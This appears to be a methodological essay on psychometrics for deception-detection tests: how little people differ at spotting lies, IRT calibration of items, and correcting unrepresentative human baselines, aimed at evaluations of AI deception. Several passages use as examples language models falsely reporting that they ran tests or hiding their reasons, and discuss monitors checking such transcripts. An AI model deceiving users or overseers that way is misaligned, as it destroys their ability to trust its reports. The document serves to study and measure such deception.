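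Differences between messages explained 21% of the variance in accuracy, while differences between judges explained less than 0.01%. Senders did not differ reliably in how detectable they were. Differences between judges did explain 12% of the variance in whether people answered "lie" or "truth", and 46% of the variance in confidence. Some judges were more trusting or more confident than others, but they were no more accurate.

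Most of the 21% reflects truth bias. Participants believed 71% of the true statements and 69% of the false ones, so they were right about 71% of truths and 31% of lies. This difference in accuracy between truths and lies accounts for 16.8 of the 21 percentage points.

Those belief rates also show a weakness in the evidence, because they imply an average d′ of about 0.06, a quarter of the figure in Bond and DePaulo's first meta-analysis. If the videos contained almost no usable signs of lying, even a very perceptive judge could hardly have done well. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview* similarly found, with different material, that the variance between judges was negligible compared with the effect of whether the interviewee was lying.

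The published estimates near zero may also be somewhat too low, because the usual correction for random spread ignores differences in bias. A judge who calls every statement honest always scores exactly 50% on a balanced test. Scores in a group with varied biases therefore have less random spread than the correction assumes, so it subtracts too much. If bias varies as much as Volz and colleagues found, an analysis that ignores bias could miss a true spread in accuracy of about four points on a balanced test of 16 messages.

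### Are there lie detection wizards?

Even if most people differ little in their ability to detect lies, a few could be exceptional. The psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman looked for such people and found 50, whom they called "wizards". To qualify, a person had to score at least 80% on two or more of three tests on which the average was close to 50%.

Luck could produce many such people. If each test had ten items, a guesser would have a 5.5% chance of scoring at least eight on any one of them and a 0.9% chance of doing so on two or more. Out of 10,000 guessers, about 86 would qualify. Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal made a statistical case against wizards in 2007, and the dispute became bitter. Ekman, O'Sullivan and a colleague answered a later critique by Bond with *Scoring and reporting*, in which they accused him of a "tortured re-interpretation" of a manuscript they had never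 published.

The best argument that "wizards", people with exceptional skill at detecting lies, exist is that luck should produce high scorers at the same rate in every group. O'Sullivan reported that thousands of college students had produced no wizards, when guessing alone should have produced dozens. This is strong evidence if the students took the same three tests under the same conditions, but it shows very little if most of them took only one test.

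Retesting is a better check, because someone who scores well by luck is unlikely to do so again. Two correctional officers who judged videotaped statements by paroled felons scored above 80% in a first assessment and 90% in a second, with no sign of response bias. Stewart, Wright and Atherton also think accuracy varies between people when the lies are high-stakes, unlike most lies in laboratory studies.

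Both sides could be right. If one person in 1,000 were right 80% of the time and everyone else guessed, the standard deviation of true accuracy would be 0.95 percentage points, which fits the 2008 meta-analysis. The wizards would raise the population's average by only 0.03 points, so researchers could ignore them when estimating a human baseline.

Wizards at detecting lies would matter to an organization that wanted to hire them, but it would struggle to find them. If 10,000 people from this population took three ten-item tests, about eight wizards would meet O'Sullivan and Ekman's standard, along with 86 lucky guessers, so more than nine in ten of the apparent wizards would have ordinary ability.

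### How many items a ranking would take

On a balanced two-way test, luck adds a variance of about 2,500/k to a judge's percentage score, where k is the number of items. If s is the true standard deviation between judges in percentage points, then

reliability = s² / (s² + 2,500/k)

If judges' true accuracy has a standard deviation of one percentage point, a 50-item test has a reliability of 1/51, or about 0.02. Reaching 0.70 would take about 5,800 items, or 97 hours per judge at a minute per item.

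The studies disagree on how much people truly differ in detecting lies, and the required test length is very sensitive to the size of that difference. The table converts each result into the same terms.

| Evidence | Implied true spread between judges (points) | Items needed for reliability of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Bond and DePaulo, corrected spread | under 1 | over 5,800 |
| Bond and DePaulo, reliability of 0.13 (assuming 16 messages) | about 5 | about 250 |
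| Law and colleagues, English speakers | about 6 | about 160 |
| Law and colleagues, German speakers | about 2 | about 1,400 |
| Volz and colleagues | under 0.5 | over 18,000 |

Bond and DePaulo's two figures are far apart. The larger estimates come from a pooled reliability and from one small sample, so I think a spread of one or two points is more likely than five or six, though the hidden effect of bias means it could be somewhere in between. Even in the most favorable row, the test is longer than most volunteers would finish. Response bias is much easier to measure. If differences between judges explain 12% of the variance in answers, as Volz and colleagues found, fewer than 20 items would give a reliability of 0.70.

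At a reliability of 0.02, a person's score is almost useless for estimating their skill. Suppose the average judge is right 54% of the time and one judge scores 64% on 50 items. The best estimate of that judge's true accuracy is 54.2%, because nearly all of the ten-point lead is probably luck.

### What happens inside the model

The two-parameter model works particularly badly when judges barely differ. Software usually fixes the standard deviation of ability at 1, whatever the real spread. A true spread of one percentage point is about 0.04 logits, so the model can fit the data only if the items' discriminations are around 0.04, compared with 0.5 for a weakly discriminating item in the earlier example.

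When an item's discrimination is close to zero, its difficulty estimate becomes extreme. With a discrimination of 0.04, an item that 70% of people get right has a difficulty of about −21, or 21 standard deviations below the average judge. If sampling error changes the discrimination to −0.04, the difficulty becomes about +21, even though the same 70% of people got the item right.

Such sign changes would be common. With 500 judges, the standard error of a discrimination would be about 0.09 even if the judges' abilities were known exactly, so about one item in three would have a negative estimate by chance. An evaluator who discarded those items as faulty would be selecting on noise. θ may also represent response bias instead of skill, as described earlier.

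The Rasch model works better when people differ little in skill. It keeps all discriminations equal and allows the estimated spread of ability to shrink towards zero. Each item's difficulty then reflects little more than the share of people who got it right. Estimating that share takes many judges per item, but they don't have to differ in skill. Nor do they have to differ for the group's average to be precise. Researchers therefore can't rank people of nearly equal skill, but they can still use their answers to set a human baseline and measure item difficulty.

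People differ so little in their ability to detect lies that the human standard deviation is a poor unit for describing an AI system. If people average 54% with a true standard deviation of one percentage point, a language model that scores 60% gets six more answers right in every hundred than the average person. Describing it as six standard deviations above the human average makes it sound superhuman.

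### When people might differ more

These results all come from people who watched or listened to a stranger and had to rely on impressions. Someone judging an AI system's work often has more evidence. When a language model tells its user that it ran a set of tests, a judge with access to the execution log can look for the tests, and a judge who can read code can see whether the tests would have worked. People differ widely in this kind of technical knowledge.

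A made-up example shows how much this could change. Suppose that a fifth of the judges can check the log and are right 90% of the time, while the rest are right 54% of the time. The true spread would then be about 14 points, and about 25 items would be enough for a reliability of 0.70. IRT would work well here, but θ would mostly measure the ability to read logs and would not predict performance on transcripts with nothing to check.

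Training may also account for some differences. Law and colleagues cite research in which content analysis raised accuracy to 71%. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, report that a simpler rule, relying on the single best cue, also helps. In related experiments, that cue was the message's level of detail. Existing beliefs about cues may matter less. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, in *I Told You So!*, found that beliefs about verbal cues were associated with detecting truths but not lies.

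Teaching every judge a method raises average accuracy but doesn't necessarily make skill vary more. Skill varies more when only some judges have learned the method. If half of a group used content analysis and scored 71%, while the other half scored 54%, a test would need about 75 items to reach a reliability of 0.70. That test would mostly measure who had been trained, which an evaluator could find out by asking the judges.

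Training has recently improved people's performance on a different task, telling AI-generated faces from real ones. The University of Southampton (2026) tested a training tool called DISCERN-AI on more than 600 people. Its instructions include ignoring smooth skin and smiling, which do not help to distinguish the two. The researchers tested people before and after training, compared them with an untrained group, and ran a surprise follow-up test 20 days later. Training raised performance from below chance to above it. Hits rose and false alarms fell, so the trainees had become better at the task rather than just more suspicious.

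*Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that training people to look at the right visual cues nearly doubled their accuracy at spotting generated faces. That figure is harder to interpret without the false alarm rate.

*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found that training raised the performance of super-recognizers, people with exceptional face recognition skills, above chance. The University of Reading's *Five minutes of training could help you spot fake AI faces* reports that the training improved super-recognizers and typical participants equally. An equal gain raises the human baseline but leaves the differences between people about the same.

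Detecting generated faces may be unusually easy to teach, because the faces can contain visible errors that an instructor can point out, whereas a false statement can be well formed. A transcript in which a model contradicts its own log also contains an error to point out, but one in which a model hides its reasons for a recommendation may not.

No published study appears to have measured how much people differ in detecting deception by an AI model. The research on human senders may not carry over, and people could differ more or less than they do with human senders. Text removes the face and voice, which could leave judges with even fewer cues, but long transcripts may contain contradictions that careful readers find and others miss. Familiarity with language models could also help some judges, or make them more suspicious without making them more accurate.

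Before choosing IRT, an evaluator could test fairly cheaply how much judges differ in skill. If 200 people each judged the same 40 transcripts, half of them deceptive, the evaluator could usually detect a true spread in accuracy of five percentage points or more, provided that the analysis separated skill from bias. A smaller spread might go undetected, but ranking individual judges would then take hundreds of transcripts per person anyway.

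## What makes a deceptive item hard, and how difficulty is estimated

People barely differ in their skill at detecting lies, but the items they judge vary widely in difficulty. Some liars fool nearly everyone and others almost no one. A human baseline therefore depends heavily on which items the pilot group judged, and an evaluator who wants to correct for this has to estimate each item's difficulty. Because there are only two possible answers, "hard" also needs a careful definition.

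### The chance floor

The Rasch model lets a weak judge's chance of success fall towards zero, but on a balanced two-way test anyone can be right half the time by tossing a coin. The usual correction raises the bottom of the curve to 50%:

P(correct) = 0.5 + 0.5σ(a(θ − b))

A judge whose ability is far below an item's difficulty, b, succeeds 50% of the time, the same as guessing. A judge whose ability equals b succeeds 75% of the time, halfway between guessing and certainty, and a judge whose ability is far above b almost always succeeds.

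Suppose 54% of people judge an item correctly. If the average person has an ability of 0, the Rasch model gives the item a difficulty of −0.16, so it looks slightly easy. The floor model with a = 1 gives it a difficulty of 2.44, which is more sensible because people who beat a coin toss by only four percentage points have found the item hard.

The floor model assumes that judges who can't tell will pick an answer at random. In practice they usually go with an impression, which can be wrong. An honest witness who pauses, corrects a date and changes the subject may strike most people as lying. If only 26% of judges believe the witness, no value of b fits, because raising b lowers the predicted accuracy toward 50% but never below it.

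The model from the earlier section, which gives each item a suspicion term s, can handle such items. The table shows the model applied to six made-up items, using the average person's bias and sensitivity (β = −0.28 and δ = 0.36).

| Item | Suspicion, s | People who judge it correctly | Difficulty in the floor model (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, sounds evasive | 1.5 | 26% | none fits |
| Honest, ordinary | 0 | 61% | 1.23 |
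| Honest, sounds frank | −1.5 | 88% | −1.11 |
| Deceptive, clumsy | 1.5 | 80% | −0.42 |
| Deceptive, ordinary | 0 | 47.5% | none fits |
| Deceptive, smooth | −1.5 | 17% | none fits |

The floor model fails on ordinary lies as well as on extreme items. People tend to believe statements, so they correctly identify slightly fewer than half of all lies, which puts the average lie in the research literature below the floor.

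*An Audit of Measurement Quality and Answer Bias* (2026) analyzed classroom polls in which students leaned towards "True" on true/false questions. Letting discrimination vary between questions greatly improved the fit, but adding a guessing parameter barely helped. Most of those questions were easy for the students, though, so few answers came from the range where guessing matters. Deception items are much harder, so the polls are weak evidence about whether a guessing parameter would help with them.

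The floor model is more plausible when judges can work out the answer from evidence in the item. If a log shows that a language model never ran the tests it reported, judges who read the log will know the answer, and the rest may be close to guessing. For items that people judge by impression, the suspicion term is the better choice.

Evaluators can also reduce the effect of response bias by changing the question. *Face Identification Proficiency Test Designed Using Item Response Theory* notes that signal detection measures cannot remove response bias from a single item, because a pair of photographs of the same person can produce hits but never false alarms. The researchers instead showed three photographs and asked which one was of a different person. They gave 225 such triads to 197 students and fitted the Rasch model. An evaluator of deception could similarly show two transcripts and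 ask which is deceptive, so that a general tendency to suspect deception would not favor either answer. Some items would still mislead people, such as one that pairs a nervous honest sender with a smooth liar. In the face test, only 17% of students solved the hardest triad, although guessing would succeed 33% of the time.

### When better judges do worse

An item has negative discrimination if the chance of a correct judgement falls as ability rises. An item that most people get wrong doesn't necessarily have this property, since it might fool 74% of judges at every level of ability. Suppose the best judges in a group succeed by noticing hesitation, which accompanies most of the lies in the test. When an honest speaker hesitates, these judges will be wrong more often than judges who notice nothing, so the item's curve in the two-parameter model slopes downwards. A negative value of a doesn't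 allow the floor model to represent below-chance accuracy, because its curve would only fall from 100% to 50%.

A simple check is the item–rest correlation, the correlation between success on one item and the score on all the others. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) computed it for language models on the knowledge test MMLU. One question had a correlation of 0.84. Two others had values near or below zero, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on them. *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025) gives the standard interpretation of such values: something is wrong with the item, such as ambiguous wording.

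That interpretation is unreliable for deception items because noise and response bias can also produce negative values. A negative value is a reason to reread the item before deciding whether to delete it.

### Calibration step by step

Calibration starts with a pilot in which people judge the items. No one can judge hundreds of transcripts, so the evaluator divides them into overlapping sets. Schroeders and Gnambs (2024), in *Example 1*, plan a pilot with two test versions of 18 items each. Six items appear in both versions, so the pilot covers 30 items and the shared ones connect the two groups. In a deception pilot, each version should contain both labels. The evaluator should assign people to versions at random and record their answers as well as whether they were right.

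Software then estimates the item parameters. For the suspicion model, it fits a logistic regression that treats judges and items as random samples. This regression pulls extreme estimates towards the average when they rest on few answers, which helps in a small pilot. The two-parameter model is riskier because it gives extreme difficulty estimates to items with near-zero discrimination. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a single such item can dominate the average difficulty of a subject.

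The next step is to check the model's fit. Infit, a common fit statistic, compares the squared gaps between answers and predictions with the size the model expects, giving more weight to the most informative answers. A value of 1 is ideal. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong reviewed items with values of 1.30 or above, where answers are too erratic, and interpreted values below 0.70 as a sign that answers were too predictable.

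Infit is nearly useless when judges barely differ. If the fitted model gives every judge a 54% chance on an item and 54% of them get it right, the average squared difference between their scores and the predicted probability is 0.54 × 0.46. This is exactly the value expected under the model, so infit equals 1 whatever is wrong with the item.

Checking pairs of items is more informative. The statistic Q3 measures whether people who do unexpectedly well on one item also do unexpectedly well on another. Song and Hong used a warning level of 0.20, and two pairs exceeded it on a version of Q3 adjusted for its average. The items in each pair were about similar tasks, such as setting up hardware. For deception items, the model used to predict people's answers should include a bias term. Otherwise any two lies will seem related because suspicious judges get both right.

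The evaluator then removes or repairs faulty items. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) counts items as bad if they test skills other than the intended one, for instance through quirks of format. If only the deceptive transcripts in a set end abruptly, judges can identify them by the ending alone. Repairing such an item changes its difficulty, so it needs new pilot answers.

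Finally, the evaluator keeps some items that fit the model well unpublished, to use as anchors. The next pilot group judges them alongside new items, and fixing the anchors' parameters at their old values puts the new items on the old scale. If an anchor's difficulty has changed by more than sampling error can explain, the evaluator should stop using it as an anchor.

Item difficulties don't have to be very precise for this to work. *Item Recalibration and Stability* (Lunz and Bergstrom, 1995) re-estimated item difficulties from samples of 30, 50 and 100 candidates. The difficulties were unstable, but no candidate's estimated ability moved by more than its standard error of 0.3 logits. Random errors in the difficulties largely cancelled out over the test, but errors in the same direction, such as those from an unusually skilled pilot group, would not.

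### Hard, mislabelled or ambiguous

An item that most people get wrong may be hard, or its label may be wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, separate the two with a four-parameter model:

P(correct) = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b))

The parameter c is the lowest chance that a judge agrees with the official answer, and d is the highest, the chance for an arbitrarily strong judge. If an item is hard but correctly labelled, d is close to 1 because the strongest judges succeed, but if it is mislabelled, d is low because stronger judges increasingly reject the official answer. Land and Bikel fit each item twice, with d fixed first at 1 and then at 0, and flag the item as a probable labelling error if the fit is better with d at 0.

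They applied this to 114 AI models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 items with the strongest signal, 95% were judged mislabelled. One official answer stated that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings. Ranking items by low discrimination in a plain two-parameter model found fewer errors (72.5% of the top 200). Counting how many of the ten best models' answers differed from the label did almost as well as the full method (91.5%). They also used language models to decide which labels were wrong, so the percentages measure agreement with AI reviewers, not with human experts.

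The method needs reliably good judges, and ordinary people are not reliably good at judging strangers' statements. It also can't distinguish a misleading item from a mislabelled one. An honest statement that sounds evasive can produce the same falling curve as a lie recorded as honest. Land and Bikel list ambiguity and extreme difficulty as other possible causes of a low d.

The evaluator therefore has to check a suspect item's label against evidence other than the answers, such as the sender's instructions or the log of what a language model did. If the evidence supports the label, the item should stay, because misleading senders are part of the task and removing them would raise everyone's score. If reviewers with access to all the evidence still disagree, the item is ambiguous and should be left out of the main score. For example, they might disagree about whether a model was being deceptive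 when it said its code "should work" after running half the tests. Labels for deception by AI models can also be uncertain for deeper reasons, which are discussed in a later section.

Wrong labels lower the scores of good judges more than those of poor ones. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, an AI judge that is actually right 90% of the time scores 86%, while people who are right 54% of the time score 53.6%, so the AI's apparent lead shrinks from 36 points to 32.4. Wrong labels can also raise the scores of judges that have learned them. Land and Bikel found one AI model that agreed with 78% of the labels they had flagged as errors, compared with 38% for similar models, possibly because its training data overlapped with the benchmarks.

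### How many judgements an item needs

If a proportion p of n people judge an item correctly, the standard error of the item's log-odds is 1/√(np(1 − p)). For an item that 54% get right, the standard error is 0.37 with 30 judgements and 0.14 with 200. The 95% interval for the percentage correct runs from about 36% to 72% with 30 judgements and from 47% to 61% with 200.

Linacre (1994), in *Sample Size and Item Calibration [or Person Measure] Stability*, gives rules of thumb for sample size under the Rasch model. About 30 people are enough to place an item within one logit of its true difficulty with 95% confidence, about 100 to place it within half a logit, and 250 for high-stakes tests.

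One logit is a wide margin for deception items. After accounting for truth bias, the messages that Volz and colleagues studied varied in detectability with a standard deviation of roughly ten percentage points, or 0.4 logits. With that spread, just over half of the observed variation in difficulty among items with the same label would be real rather than sampling error at 30 judgements per item, rising to about nine-tenths at 200. An evaluator who picks the "hardest" items from a pilot of 30 people should therefore expect them to be considerably easier when retested.

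These figures don't apply to the floor model, which needs far more data because a large change in difficulty near the floor barely changes the success rate. For the same 54% item with a = 1, the standard error of b is about 0.96 with 200 judgements, and reducing it to 0.14 would take about 9,100. About one time in seven, 200 judgements would give a success rate of 50% or less, for which the model gives no finite estimate of difficulty.

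### More people or more items?

Levine, Daiku and Masip (2021), in *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size*, studied how to divide a fixed number of judgements. They used data from an experiment in which 50 people each answered eight short questions, such as one about a favorite vacation destination, and lied on about half. Everyone judged everyone else, which produced 19,348 usable judgements with an average accuracy of 55%. They then drew thousands of smaller simulated experiments from these data and recorded how much average accuracy varied.

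With 500 judgements in total, the standard deviation was 6.2 percentage points when 500 judges assessed one sender and 3.2 points when one judge assessed 500 senders. A balanced split of 20 and 25 reduced it to 2.6 points. With one sender, doubling the number of judges to 1,000 only reduced the standard deviation from 6.2 to 6.0 points.

Levine and colleagues recommend at least 500 judgements, and 50 judges with at least 20 senders to keep the average within ten points of 55%. They also advise against giving each judge only one item. But their simulated judges all assessed the same senders, so giving each judge one item meant using only one sender. A thousand people who each read a different transcript would give a fairly stable average. The larger simulations also had to reuse the same people many times, because only 50 took part in the original experiment.

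In the simulations, using more judges improved estimates of response bias. Judges varied more in how often they believed senders than senders did in how often they were believed, so an evaluator measuring a group's truth bias should recruit more judges.

A rough formula shows the trade-off for accuracy. If J people make N judgements on I items, the variance of the group's average score, in squared percentage points, is about

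σ_J²/J + σ_I²/I + 2,500/N

where σ_J and σ_I are the true spreads between judges and between items. The table assumes spreads of 2 and 10 points and a budget of 1,000 judgements.

| Design | Standard error of the group average | Judgements per item | Standard error of an item's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people judge the same 20 items | 2.8 points | 50 | 0.28 |
| 20 people judge the same 50 items | 2.2 points | 20 | 0.45 |
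| 50 people judge 20 each from a pool of 200 | 1.8 points | 5 | 0.90 |

Spreading judgements over many items gives the best estimate of the group's average but very poor estimates of each item's difficulty. An evaluator who needs both can have everyone judge the same few anchor items and draw the rest from a larger pool. For example, if 200 people each judge 30 transcripts, ten of those could be anchors, with 200 judgements each. The other 20 could come from a pool of 200, with 20 judgements each.

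The item term in the formula matters only when the evaluator draws conclusions about deception beyond the test. If people and an AI system judge the same 50 transcripts and the evaluator compares them only on those transcripts, the sampling of items adds no error.

### Items that belong together

Evaluators often produce several items from one sender or one scenario, which test makers call a testlet. Items in a testlet break the assumption of independence described earlier.

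The loss of information can be large. If n items come in groups of m, and a judge's unexplained successes within a group correlate at r, the test measures that judge about as well as n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent items would. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 transcripts, five from each of 20 scenarios, are worth about 56 independent items. Treating all 100 as independent makes the standard errors about a quarter too small.

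The remedy is an extra term for each combination of judge and group:

log-odds(judge i calls item j deceptive) = βᵢ + δᵢxⱼ + sⱼ + γᵢₖ

Here k is the scenario or sender that item j belongs to, and γᵢₖ is how much more judge i suspects that group than the other terms predict. The software estimates how much γ varies, and if the variation is close to zero, the term can be dropped. This term covers a judge who distrusts a particular sender on honest and deceptive items alike. If a judge has noticed a sender's telltale habit, the model needs another term, multiplied by the label xⱼ, because the habit helps the judge both accuse the lies and believe the truths. Estimating that term takes several honest and several deceptive items from each group.

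How much grouping matters depends on the material. In the videos Volz and colleagues used, messages differed in detectability but senders did not, so grouping by sender alone might have changed little. Transcripts that share a scenario, a system prompt and a style of cover-up are probably more alike.

If one language model wrote all the deceptive transcripts in an AI evaluation, the test has only one sender in Levine and colleagues' sense, however many transcripts it contains. Varying the scenarios helps, but it can't show whether people would detect another model's deception equally well.

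### Language models as stand-in respondents

Calibration takes many human judgements, so evaluators might want to use language models instead of people. A model can either rate how difficult each item would be for people or take the test while simulating a person.

*Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) compared language models' difficulty ratings with the official IRT difficulties of 1,031 questions from Brazil's national high school exam. Ten models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, rated each question from 1 to 10. With the best prompt for each model, the rank correlation between the ratings and the official difficulties ranged from 0.10 to 0.37. The typical error (root mean square) ranged from 1.40 to 2.25 points, higher than the 1.19 from giving every question the average difficulty.

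All ten models underestimated how difficult the questions were. OpenAI's o3 rated them about three points too low on average. Adding a constant to its ratings cut its error from 3.53 to 1.80 across prompts but left its rank correlation at 0.21, because a constant shift can't change the order of the questions.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, had language models take a test of 15 fraction problems instead, and compared the simulated pupils with 536 real ones. When simply asked to answer as a typical pupil would, most models produced pupils who were far too alike. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different patterns of right and wrong answers, compared with 267 among the real pupils.

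The researchers then gave each simulated pupil a profile stating which of five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, the pupil had mastered. These are the results for Gemini 3.0 Flash in its reasoning mode.

| Instructions | Rank correlation with human difficulty | Typical error (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 0.24 | 6.31 |
| Random profiles | 0.86 | 1.30 |
| Profiles in the proportions found among real pupils | 0.90 | 0.90 |

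This was the strongest case. With profiles, the smaller Qwen 3.5 27B still had rank correlations below 0.5 and errors of around four logits. The best condition also used the real pupils' answers to set the mix of profiles, and an evaluator with new items wouldn't have those answers.

Zhou and colleagues explain why simulations with language models tend to estimate the rank order of items better than their absolute difficulty. The models are trained to give correct answers, which makes every item look too easy, and the people they simulate are too similar, which distorts the spacing between items. Shifting all the difficulties equally or squeezing them together uniformly doesn't change which item is harder. In an earlier study they cite, answers from GPT-3.5 ranked items well (a correlation of 0.87) but missed their difficulties by 1.9 logits on a scale running from about −2 to 2. The simulated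 people still have to make some mistakes, because items that nearly all of them get right can't be ranked reliably.

For deception, AI judges may not even rank items correctly by difficulty. The AI judges in Markowitz and Levine's experiment got 85.8% of lies and 19.5% of truths right. Calibrating on their answers would give the average lie a Rasch difficulty of −1.80 and the average truth 1.42, making lies look easier than truths. For people, lies are harder, with figures of 0.10 for lies and −0.46 for truths. The AI judges might still rank the lies correctly relative to one another, which an evaluator could test by comparing their ranking with human answers to a sample of items.

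Profiles would also be harder to write. A fraction problem breaks down into known skills, but there is no agreed list of the skills that make a person good at judging honesty, and many human errors come from misleading impressions. Telling a model about a person's weaknesses may not be enough to make it answer as that person would, either. When Song and Hong's personas said that the person hadn't used the internet in the past month, the model chose the lowest rating for computer skills in 17% of answers, compared with 78% for real people in that position. The simulated answers had high internal consistency (about 0.94), so a standard reliability check would not have exposed the problem.

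Simulated judges are cheap enough to use before a pilot. Zhou and colleagues paid between 3 cents and 14 dollars per 100 simulated pupils. An evaluator could use such judges to find transcripts with obvious giveaways and to choose a varied set for people to read, then estimate the difficulties from the human answers alone.

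## Pilot samples full of experts, and how to correct for them

A human baseline from a pilot of the evaluator's own colleagues may greatly overestimate how well the general public would perform. Several statistical methods can adjust an unrepresentative sample towards a wider population, but the evaluator first has to decide which population the baseline should represent.

### Choosing a target population

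A company that sells a chatbot may want to know how often the chatbot's deceptive answers would fool its users, so the users are the target population. A laboratory considering replacing its human reviewers with an automated monitor should compare the monitor with those reviewers, working with their usual tools and time limits. A claim that a model detects deception "better than people" calls for a sample of the general public. A model could beat the public and lose to trained reviewers on the same items, and both results would be correct. Specialists in AI deception are useful for checking the transcripts, because if even they can't tell which ones are deceptive, the transcripts may not contain enough evidence for anyone to tell.

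*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, in order to cover the full range of human ability while also testing skills that people usually develop through schooling. The proposal is to report the percentage of this sample that an AI system outperforms. That percentage could mislead for deception detection, because people barely differ in skill and a lead of a few points would put a system ahead of almost everyone.

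A narrow population is fine if the researchers describe it honestly. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents a questionnaire about how reliable people find language models. Its developers excluded anyone with professional experience in AI development because the questionnaire is meant for ordinary users. They describe their participants as a convenience sample of German- or English-speaking adults and do not claim the sample is diverse.

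*PICon* (2026), which tests how consistently language models play a persona, used 63 people as its human baseline. The researchers found them by snowball sampling, in which participants recruit people they know, and stopped once the average scores had settled. The sample skewed towards Koreans. Stable averages suggest that more people of the same kind would score about the same, but, as the researchers acknowledge, they aren't evidence of how people the sampling didn't reach would score.

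### What benchmark reports disclose

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 101 reports that introduced tests for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and 28 of the other 49 gave a human score but not the number of participants. One report stated a time limit, and one stated the screen resolution.

Such details can determine whether people or AI models score higher. The same researchers had 153 people answer questions about images under four viewing conditions. People were right 67% of the time when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81% of the time when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat people in the first of these conditions and 6 in the second. In a deception test, the corresponding details are how long people could read,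 whether they could open the execution log and whether anyone told them what share of the transcripts was deceptive.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a report should disclose. They wrote their standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, but most of it would suit deception tests too. A report with a human baseline should state:

- how many people took part, their qualifications and how the evaluator recruited them;
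- anything about recruitment likely to bias the sample, such as drawing every expert from one research group;
- the human results with a measure of uncertainty, and any differences between the human and AI versions of the test;
- how much time people had, what resources they could use and what motivated them to try hard.

An evaluator who has no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer who tested eight colleagues and described them fully would satisfy it, and readers would at least know who was in the baseline. McCaslin and colleagues also consider experts the most informative baseline in most cases, because people often treat expert-level performance as the threshold for danger in chemistry and biology. In deception, the people at risk are often ordinary users, so an expert baseline alone would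 leave out the most important group.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against this standard. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted human scores on a virology test, although OpenAI and Anthropic had included them in theirs. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Gemini's six results, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level on the others. The original comparison with older Gemini models could not have shown this. Reed and colleagues point out that the new comparison is still flawed, because on the virology test the experts had to find every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one.

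### A pilot of colleagues

Suppose 40 people each judge the same 20 transcripts. Thirty are AI researchers, who get 75% right, and ten are lay people, who get 55% right. The raw average is 70%. If only 2% of the target population has the researchers' expertise, the baseline should be

0.02 × 75% + 0.98 × 55% = 55.4%

A language model that scores 65% is five points below the raw baseline and almost ten points above the corrected one.

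The correction makes the baseline less precise, because ten lay people now carry 98% of the weight. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each participant's weight. Here each researcher has a weight of 0.02/30 and each lay person 0.98/10, so the effective sample falls from 40 to about 10. If people within each group are equally skilled, the standard error of the baseline rises from 1.6 to 3.5 points. Adding ten lay people would double the effective sample, but it would stay at about 10 if thirty researchers were added instead.

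An evaluator needs only a rough estimate of the share of experts. If the share were 10% instead of 2%, the baseline would be 57%. An error in the lay score matters far more, because it changes the baseline by almost the same amount.

The same problem arises in IRT. Software usually sets the average ability of the people who supplied the data to 0, whoever they are. Suppose a typical member of the pilot has a 75% chance of judging an item correctly. Under the chance-floor model, that item has a difficulty of 0. If its discrimination is 1, someone one logit lower in ability has a 0.5 + 0.5σ(−1), or about 63%, chance of judging it correctly. If the public is one logit below the pilot, an evaluator who treats the pilot as typical will place every item and every AI system one logit too low on the public's scale.

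### Weighting by population share

The calculation that turned 70% into 55.4% is a simple case of poststratification. The evaluator divides the population into cells, averages the scores in each cell and weights each average by the cell's share of the population. This works if the sampled people in a cell resemble the unsampled ones. If the ten lay people were friends of the researchers, younger and better educated than most, weighting by expertise would not correct for that.

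Adding variables helps with such differences but soon produces more cells than participants. Two levels of expertise, four age groups, three levels of education and a yes-or-no question about programming make 48 cells, but the pilot has 40 participants.

Multilevel regression and poststratification deals with thin cells by adding a statistical model. *Visualising Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2022) divides it into two stages. In the first, a regression estimates the outcome in each cell from the cell's characteristics. In the second, the analyst averages these estimates using the known size of each cell:

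baseline = Σ Nⱼp̂ⱼ / Σ Nⱼ

Here Nⱼ is the number of people in cell j of the population and p̂ⱼ is the regression's estimate of their accuracy.

The regression pulls estimates from small cells towards its predictions for similar people. Suppose a cell contains two participants who each judged 20 transcripts and got 65% right overall, while the regression predicts 55% for people like them. Their 40 judgements have a sampling variance of about 2,500/40 = 62.5 squared points. If true cell averages vary around the regression's predictions with a standard deviation of 3 points, a variance of 9, the estimate moves 9/(9 + 62.5) of the way from 55% to 65%, which gives 56.3%. Simple weighting would have used 65%, even though most of the 10-point gap is probably luck.

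*Know your population and know your model* (2019) explains the method to psychologists with the example of a simulated university of 4,222 undergraduates. The analyst wants to estimate the students' average math anxiety from an unrepresentative sample. They first obtain demographic data on all the students and count how many have each combination of characteristics. A multilevel model fitted to the sample, with predictors including gender and major, then gives an estimate for each combination. The analyst averages these estimates, weighting each by the number of students with that combination.

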